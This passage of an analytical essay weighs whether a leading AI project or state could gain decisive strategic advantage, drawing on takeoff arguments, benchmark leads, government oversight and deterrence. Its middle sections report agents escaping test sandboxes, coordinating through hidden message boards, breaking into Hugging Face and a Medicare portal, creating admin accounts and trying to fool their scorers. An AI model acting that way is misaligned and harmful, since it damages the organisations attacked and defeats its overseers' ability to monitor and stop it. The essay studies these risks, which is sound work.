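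Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent case. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of these models. OpenAI released the first of them that September. The advance was broad and, by the standards of the field, large. But OpenAI's o1 kept first place for only a little over three months before a Google model passed it. Hanson's third condition therefore failed, as LeCun's argument about diffusion would also predict, even though the first two were at least partly met.

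### Kokotajlo's thirty years

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single winner was possible even without a sudden jump. For the sake of argument, he accepted a claim he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo first claims that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. He expresses this in Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. His other examples are that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, that fighter planes would easily beat those of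 30 years earlier, and that small, technologically advanced nations regularly defeated huge empires in colonial wars. He adds that by 1910 any one of the great powers could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in its way.

Next he applies the speed-up. If 30 years was enough during the Industrial Revolution, then 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times faster. The condition is

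lead × speed-up ≥ 30 years.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the objection that no project could get that far ahead unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, a project either publishes each discovery or keeps it secret, and it can use its own secrets and all public ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, one project has 50 secrets, and twenty others have 40 each. The others have 800 secrets in total, but each can use only 1,040 ideas, while the leader can use 1,050. If access to more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage grows.

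Secrets can get out through leaks, spies and sales. He argues that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times more common, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. DeepMind was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year at the time, so a project could evidently survive for years without selling much. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one company.

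He concluded from this that there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the *ability* to take over. He stressed that a project might have the ability and not use it. He worried mainly about a leading project whose AI had goals of its own.

One figure in the post is wrong. In Kokotajlo's closing sketch, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he says is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying six months by Christiano's range of 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. Kokotajlo's figures fit a lead of a year and a half. A six-month lead meets his own condition only if the speed-up is at least 60, so his sketch works only in the upper part of Christiano's range.

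The 30-year figure is also shaky. Readers of the post pointed out that the Germany of 1939, if transported to 1910, would have run out of fuel and suitable steel, and that the United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons decades more advanced than its opponents' but still suffered a political defeat. Another reader said the figure came from states that already made up a sizeable part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year had about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income, so it would have to double about seventeen times before comparing it with a great power made sense. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had started with less than that share of Mexico's income and ruled the country three years later. But local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped Cortés, so his success is poor evidence of what a technological lead can do alone.

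### Christiano's objections

Christiano's main objection, made in the comments, was that a project refusing to sell its inventions would fall behind. Companies use the money from sales to fund more inventions, so the project would have less to spend than an ordinary competitor. If its technology was so good that it could outgrow everybody anyway, it could sell products and take over the economy in the normal way. Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run, because investors or a rich parent company can fund a project for years. Others in the discussion pointed out that investors who don't share in a boom soon become poor compared with those who do, so in a very fast-growing economy they might not be able to fund it for that long.

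A way to avoid choosing between selling and hoarding came up in the same discussion. Google sells the benefits of its search engine without revealing how it works, and AI developers now do the same when they charge for answers and keep the weights private. This helps Kokotajlo's argument, since the leader can have both revenue and secrets. But selling answers doesn't protect the secrets perfectly. If Anthropic is right about MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude, a rival learned how to build a better model from answers Anthropic had sold it.

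Christiano's other objection concerns compute. Suppose progress depends mostly on computing power and one project has more of it than everyone else combined. When AI is the most valuable thing in the economy, he argued, that project must already account for a large part of the world's spending, and he would call it a coalition of states. He also considered a project with more compute than any single rival but only a small part of the world's total. If scale matters so much, he wrote, only a gigantic market failure could leave the largest project so small, and anyone proposing this scenario has to explain it. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant this kind of project and was not sure whether it required such a failure. A defender could reply that investors do sometimes miss huge opportunities, but it is fair to ask why they would miss this one.

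They disagreed less about states. Christiano accepted that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and win a war easily, and he expected this to happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. Kokotajlo thought a decisive advantage was much more likely if a state was involved. They still disagreed about whether a company could gain one without a state's involvement.

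### The test on real gaps

Given measurements of real leads, one can calculate how much progress would have to speed up for each to be equivalent to a 30-year lead. The results are rough because the calculation assumes that today's rate of progress equals the Industrial Revolution's, which nobody has established.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Four months is a third of a year, so the speed-up would have to be 90. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. A seven-week lead would need a speed-up of about 220, more than twice the top of Christiano's range.

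Neither figure measures one developer's lead over the next. The open-weight lag measures how long a capability takes to become available to everyone, and a second closed developer usually matches it sooner. The seven-week figure measures how long one model stays first, and the model that replaces it may come from the same company. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was first for four weeks before OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro replaced it, so those four weeks don't measure OpenAI's lead over Anthropic or Google.

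The relevant lead can be calculated from the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in July 2026. For each record-setting model, the table lists the first model from a different developer to match or beat its score.

| Record model | Released | First rival to match it | Lead | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI), 9 July 2025 | 12 weeks | 130 |
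| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 15 weeks | 106 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 6 weeks | 260 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | 3 weeks | 480 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | 8 weeks | 200 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 16 April 2026 | 10 weeks | 160 |
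| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), 28 May 2026 | 12 weeks | 130 |

GPT-5.5 Pro set the next record in April 2026, with a score of 161.3. Seven weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, effectively a tie.

The median lead is ten weeks. None of the seven leads would amount to 30 years even at a speed-up of 100, though GPT-5's comes close. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had a much longer lead in 2023, when it held first place for about a year. A lead that long would amount to 30 years at a speed-up of only 30.

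Single rows of the table are not very reliable. The index gives GPT-5.2 Pro a range of 152 to 161 and Claude Opus 4.6 a range of 152 to 163, so either could be the better model. Small revisions to the scores also move the dates. In the scores that Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which would cut that ten-week lead to two weeks. The general picture is more reliable because other measurements agree with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. These work like chess ratings, so Anthropic would beat OpenAI in about 53% of votes, whereas Kokotajlo's conquering state needed about 90%. Voters' preferences are a poor guide, though, to what a model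 could do in a conflict.

Companies also change places. According to one analysis of Epoch's index up to February 2026, OpenAI was at one point almost six months behind the trend of the best models, and Meta went from five months behind to more than nineteen, even though it had more money and chips than most of its rivals.

The result is different for states. Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps between four and fourteen months. A seven-month lead would need a 51-fold speed-up and a fourteen-month lead a 26-fold one, both within Christiano's range. This supports his and Kokotajlo's shared view that a leading state is a more plausible candidate than a leading company. But several competing companies hold the American lead, and the government would have to combine their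 work before it could act as one builder.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

All of this assumes that a lead stays the same length as progress speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo concluded that this assumption was a serious error and that his original argument was wrong. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

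Suppose research produces 300 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 100 that its follower lacks, which puts the follower four months behind. If research everywhere becomes 90 times faster, the follower finds 27,000 ideas a year and makes up the missing 100 in less than a day and a half. To stay four months ahead, the leader would need 9,000 secret ideas.

In general, if research becomes *s* times faster and the leader's stock of secrets grows *h* times larger, a lead that began as *T* becomes *T* × *h*/*s*. Putting this into the test gives

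(*T* × *h*/*s*) × *s* = *T* × *h* ≥ 30 years.

The speed-up cancels out. A builder with a four-month lead still needs a factor of 90, but now its private stock of ideas has to grow by that much, and faster progress in the world at large doesn't help.

How quickly the stock grows depends on where the leader's ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries and hides them all, the same thing happens, so *h* equals *s* and the original test is right. If the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

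So a company's share of the important research matters more than the size of its current lead. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Nobody has measured that share for any company. OpenAI had about 28% of the compute that the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, but only about 9% of the world's AI compute, and it used much of its compute to serve customers. Whether OpenAI is near 30% therefore depends largely on whether anyone outside the five is doing strategically relevant research.

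Kokotajlo did not give up his conclusion altogether. When a reader suggested that technology might speed up much more than spying and leaking do, he agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, but he was unsure whether it would be enough to offset the fact that leads had shrunk. He also said he imagined a company gaining control of the American government, while Christiano had imagined a company fighting a war against a government. Gaining control would need a good route to it, but a much smaller lead over other developers.

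### Whether faster research is widening leads

A single company might still get far enough ahead through an intelligence explosion. If its AI does most of its research and nobody else has an AI as good, the company could accumulate secret discoveries very quickly while the rest of the world continued at its old pace.

The public record does not yet show such a speed-up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. If AI research were feeding on itself strongly enough to change the pace of the whole field, the yearly gains should be growing. Reasoning models did bring a 90% acceleration, but it would take about seven accelerations of that size, compounding, to produce a 90-fold speed-up.

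A straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because an index has no natural unit, and a 14-point rise may be harder to achieve from a high score than from a low one. Developers are also using far more compute each year to get that rise. AI assistance could already be speeding up the work, with the line staying straight because the problems are getting harder at about the same rate.

A faster pace for the whole field would not mean a wider gap between the leader and its rivals, either. Suppose a company builds a system that doubles the speed of its research, and its nearest rival takes ten weeks to build an equally good one. In those ten weeks, the leader does work that would have taken twenty weeks before. The rival can then repeat that work in ten weeks, because its research is now twice as fast too. The leader has more secrets than before, but it is still ten weeks ahead. To lengthen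 that lead, it needs each improvement to bring about the next before the rival can copy the earlier one, or it needs to stop the rival from copying at all.

The index also dates models by when the public hears of them, so it doesn't capture how long developers had them before that. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as released on 16 April 2025 but first published on 20 December 2024. Counting from December instead of April lengthens o3's lead over Grok 4 from 12 weeks to 29 and lowers the speed-up needed from 130 to about 55. xAI also had unreleased models during those months, so the true gap could be between these figures or outside them.

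In 2019 Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition, funded by investors or governments and keeping their discoveries to themselves. So far they have done nearly the opposite. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released eleven of the models in the table above between April 2025 and May 2026, and each release gave the other companies a model to compare with their own and learn from. A company that stopped releasing its best models could turn a lead of weeks into one of unknown length. But it would also give up some of the revenue that pays for its chips, and its investors, cloud suppliers and government would have reasons to ask what it was doing with those chips.

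## Whether the owners or a government would stop it

A company that stopped releasing its best models would still have employees, shareholders, a government and foreign rivals. People who doubt takeover stories can argue that one of these would step in before the company or its system became too powerful to stop. If they are right, p(freedom) is small for every builder. But whoever steps in has to find out in time, and in 2026 even the companies running the systems often found out late. They also have to want the project to stop and have the means to stop it.

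### What OpenAI knew about its own agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no access to the internet or to other agents. The agents got out, contacted one another, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

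OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in an internal software store | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | At about this time, one team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet |
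| 27 June | Probed the internal network | An alarm sounded, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Restarted the cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alarm sounded, and investigators connected the agents with Hugging Face |
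| 23–25 July | | Shut down the models responsible |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that it was the attacker. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to unnamed people cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

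Nine days is also the most favourable count. One team saw the messages in May, eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. In June, the staff who investigated the alarm worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board, but they let the test continue. The leaders who handled the failure in July understood none of this, and they allowed the tests to restart after repairing the faults they had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Even if one team notices a problem, the people with the authority to stop a run may not.

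Once those people understood, they acted quickly. They stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, locked away the models' weights and ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. They overlooked one version of that model, which they found and shut down on 29 July. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. A critic of takeover stories can fairly answer that a test with some safeguards off is a poor guide to ordinary use, but developers run such tests on their newest models, before anybody else has seen them.

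METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. OpenAI found that this effort did not improve their scores. The agents were trying to cheat, and neither they nor the company were trying to rule anything. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

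METR's three investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They were not tasked with examining OpenAI's response to the incident, so the account of who noticed what, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI. That account is more believable because it embarrasses the company.

### Slower discoveries

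Other incidents took longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines got round the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing old training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by writing to a publicly listed email address. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the dates.

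Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the government had not noticed the breach, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in October that it might never have come to light without the company's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. It is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more.

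Other companies share OpenAI's problem. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

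In one case, an owner appears to have stepped in. Fortune (2026) describes a group of agents, about half of them with account names referring to OpenAI, that used a German wiki to communicate. When the wiki's moderators began to delete the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround where the others could find it. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with OpenAI. The researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that OpenAI staff had noticed and shut the agents down. If so, the company apparently told no one outside it.

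All these agents went unnoticed for a while, but that does not show that they could have survived being noticed. METR had drawn this distinction a few months earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially in the following months.

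A delay in discovery is also more dangerous when AI is improving faster. If AI systems were doing research at ten times the present pace, nine days would bring about as much progress as three months do now. The system that staff then tried to switch off might be much more capable than the one they had failed to notice. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators wrote that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

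### Whether owners want to stop

Both companies interrupted valuable work after these incidents. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and said in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got past the limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

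Takeover stories often assume that competition will keep companies from stopping. These pauses are evidence against that assumption, since every week without training helped a rival. They are weaker evidence about the case that matters most, because the companies stopped when their systems were misbehaving, mostly after the public had heard about it, and each company decided for itself how long to stop. A company that shelves a release also still has the model, even though customers don't.

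Owners have a reason to intervene if a system misbehaves, for example by attacking other companies, because that is bad for business, but they have no such reason while it seems obedient and very profitable, whatever its goals are. If the owners themselves are taking over, as in the version of Grace's story where the chief executive keeps command, somebody else in the company would have to stop them.

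Employees might warn the government, since a company needs many of them to train and run a frontier model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) imagines a scenario in which this could fail. A company's AI speeds up the company's research tenfold, and tests suggest that the system may soon be able to escape the company's secure network. Some of the staff are alarmed, but they don't know whom in the government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Meanwhile, the system helps colleagues who trust it argue against those who want more safety measures. The company continues because it fears that a less careful competitor would get there first.

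This scenario is invented, and real employees do leak, resign and complain. But their power also depends on the company needing them. If AI systems do most of the research, a handful of people could keep a project running after everyone else left.

### What a home government could find out

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected that a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it believed was close to a takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also steal or destroy a foreign project. Much would depend, he thought, on whether the authorities saw the breakthrough coming, and in 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for one.

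In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology that let an American-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. If the intelligence explosion was fast, a lead of months might be enough. He was confident that the government would recognize this, and he did not expect it to leave the work to a start-up.

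A government that learns of a dangerous project in time can stop it with little trouble by sending police, seizing equipment and cutting off the power. No AI company has the means to resist, except one that has already gained control of the government, which is the case Kokotajlo had in mind. Finding out in time is harder. To help governments do so, Wasil and colleagues proposed regular government interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline whose operators would recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants.

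The Australian government had nothing like this when an agent entered the Medicare portal. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said the public was relying on "the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what was happening. Australia has since set up a taskforce and is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a law. The warning came late, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra too.

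But Australia does not host OpenAI's data centres, and the American government matters much more. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a accord on "super intelligence", in which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Putting an intelligence chief in the job suggests that the American government is now giving the issue the attention that Bostrom found missing, though the appointment does not by itself give officials a way to inspect a training run.

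Voluntary oversight tends to weaken when there is something to hide. METR let any of the four companies it assessed withdraw silently until the company had approved the use of its confidential information. A company that was secretly far ahead would have the strongest reason to withdraw. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

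Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, fine developers and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, so long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research only. Even if the Act did cover such a model, an order to withdraw it from the European market would not stop the company from running it in a data centre outside the EU.

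### Sabotage by rival states

If a home government does nothing, or runs the project itself, a foreign one might still stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return. Their argument runs as follows:

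1. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence is in danger whatever happens next. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system threatens everyone.
2. The endangered state can find out about the project through spying. Hendrycks and colleagues think that at most companies a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough.
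3. It can then disable the project. It might start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, then to missiles aimed at data centres, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.
4. The builder cannot prevent this. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.
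5. A state that understands all this will expect its project to fail and will not make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They use it to argue against a US congressional commission's 2024 proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. They say that a giant desert compound would be easy to see by satellite and attack, that many of the leading researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait for the project to finish.

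The argument depends heavily on what the rival knows. A state has reason to attack if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance, in its own estimate, that the project is about to produce dominance or disaster, *s* is the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* is the loss it would otherwise suffer, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose, with invented values, that *L* is 100 and *s* is 0.5. Secretly spoiling a training run might cost 1, so a mere 2% suspicion would justify it. A missile attack on a data centre in Texas might cost 30, and the state would have to be 60% sure. Quiet sabotage is therefore likely to start early, but it may only cause delay. The attacks that could end a project need a degree of certainty that a rival may not reach until it is too late.

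In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that improves AI, for example as 10,000 copies of a model that each work 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A company could run those copies in buildings it already uses to serve customers, and satellite images would show nothing new. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about detection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But they have in mind a large state project, which would be more conspicuous than a change in how a company uses its chips.

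The Hugging Face attack gives the doubters some support, since OpenAI's staff had full access to the systems and still misread them for eight weeks. The comparison isn't exact, because a foreign spy would be looking for signs of capability, which test results or an internal memo from excited staff might reveal clearly enough.

Deterrence also needs red lines, meaning actions that both sides know will provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI companies hand over their research to AI systems gradually, so there is no single day on which they cross a line. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and class defining thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear boundaries and no final solution. They suggest inspections, agreed escalation ladders, and AI systems that could check a rival's data centre without revealing its secrets. The inspections and agreements would take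 years of diplomacy between states that distrust each other, and Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty fanciful because the side that broke it could win everything.

Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improves gradually, other states can see what is coming and either interfere or catch up. A decisive advantage therefore requires a very rapid leap, which gives rivals the least warning. This makes rival states a weaker check than they appear. In the formula for takeover, p(freedom) is the chance of escaping interference *given* that a builder already has a decisive lead. Such a builder probably gained its lead quickly or secretly, so it has a better chance of escaping sabotage than a typical project does.

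They also say a state could race without much danger of war if its adversaries didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, if the work stayed secret, or if the adversaries thought they could win. They consider secrecy almost impossible at the necessary scale. But if Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, the first condition may partly hold today. Aschenbrenner expected that to end once revenues and capabilities had grown enough. He also expected China to be able to steal American companies' key algorithms, and perhaps the weights, unless the companies tightened their security very soon. Stolen weights would give a second government the dangerous system without stopping the first project.

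### What intervention leaves behind

A government that seizes an AI project because it could decide wars is unlikely to shut the project down. Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to use such a project to keep its lead over China. The missing-actor objection treats government intervention as settling the matter, because the company can no longer act freely. But a state with an army, a police force and the power to tax would replace the company as the builder. Christiano and Kokotajlo had agreed that states were more likely than companies to gain a decisive lead anyway.

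Some invented figures show how much turns on what the government does next. Say that a company left alone has a 5% chance of producing a takeover, and that a state running the same project has a 10% chance because it begins with far more power. If there is an 80% chance that the government seizes the project and it always continues the work, the total is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%,

which is worse than the 5% with no intervention. If the government closes half of the projects it seizes, the total falls back to 5%. In this example intervention makes a takeover less likely only if the government shuts down more than half of what it takes.

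The 10% could be too high. A state could guard the weights better than a company, and it would not need to release products to pay for its chips. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer. In a close race, however, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. Katzke and Futerman add that a state would probably have to hurry and work in secret, so the public would have no say. They also warn that whoever commanded the finished system would have unprecedented power at home, even if everything went to plan abroad.

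Foreign sabotage can also change who builds the AI without preventing it from being built. If China disabled the leading American project and had one of its own close behind, the Chinese project would take the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that the United States could disable that one too. That is true only if the Americans could still find and reach the Chinese project, and they would have less time to do so than the Chinese had.

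## Whether a lead in AI could become economic dominance

A builder would still need resources even if nobody stopped it. Grace thought that the income from AI work would probably go to the system's owners. Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might end up producing nearly everything in the world without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to prevent this.

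### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, economic output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

AGI could change this if it also ran robots that did physical work. A country today can spend its output on machines and research, but it can't buy many more workers. With AI and robots it could. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and the larger economy could also afford more research to improve its machines. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

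Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

Y(t) is a country's yearly output after *t* years, and Y0 is its starting output. Its growth rate at any moment is current output times a constant *k*, so a larger economy grows faster.

Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40 units a year, do not trade, and cannot copy each other. Let *k* be 1/1800 per unit of output per year. The larger economy starts by growing at 3.3% a year and the smaller at 2.2%. After 25 years their outputs are

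60 ÷ (1 − 60 × 25/1800) = 360 and 40 ÷ (1 − 40 × 25/1800) = 90.

The larger economy has gone from 60% to 80% of the total, and it is now growing at 20% a year while the other grows at 5%.

The equation breaks down near year 30, when the larger economy's output becomes infinite. That economy's share passes 99% only about eight weeks earlier, so near-total dominance occurs when the equation is least believable. A real economy would hit limits on energy, materials and building time long before then.

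Davidson also gives a version that doesn't depend on infinite growth. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once the leader's output has doubled every two years for 14 years, it is seven doublings ahead, and its economy is 128 times as large as the other country's.

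### Trade and the need for half the world

The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely share in one another's growth, so the equation should be applied to trading blocs rather than single countries. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves, and by the same equation they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off and still outgrow the rest of the world.

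Davidson thinks a lead in AI could make the United States economically dominant. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If AI multiplied that ratio by eight, the United States would produce about 70% of world output. The same increase would take China's share from 20% to two thirds.

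There is little precedent for one country gaining economic dominance on this scale. Britain's share of world output rose by seven percentage points over 400 years. The United States would have to gain more than 45 points while the economies it was overtaking tried to copy it.

A bloc of countries could start closer to half of world output than a single country could. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, a majority the bloc would lose if Australia alone left.

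### Self-sufficiency

No country makes everything that growth requires. Companies in many countries carry out the steps in making advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be very expensive, though a gradual withdrawal would cost less. He imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, in which case a country that produced more than half of world output would still do so. If growth was extremely fast, the country would soon recover the loss, and threatening a break might be enough to win favourable terms.

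This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 of every 100 units of world output. If the break cuts its output to a third of the previous level and everyone else's to two thirds, the leader produces 20 units and the others about 27, so it loses its majority. A country that specialises in AI and relies on foreign factories might well suffer more than its partners.

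### Diffusion

Davidson finds a third objection much harder to answer, which is that followers can copy the new technologies that the leader has to discover. Japan and China did this when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. He notes that just by announcing o1, OpenAI made similar models much easier to build. Physical products are harder still to protect, because a buyer can take a chip or a robot apart.

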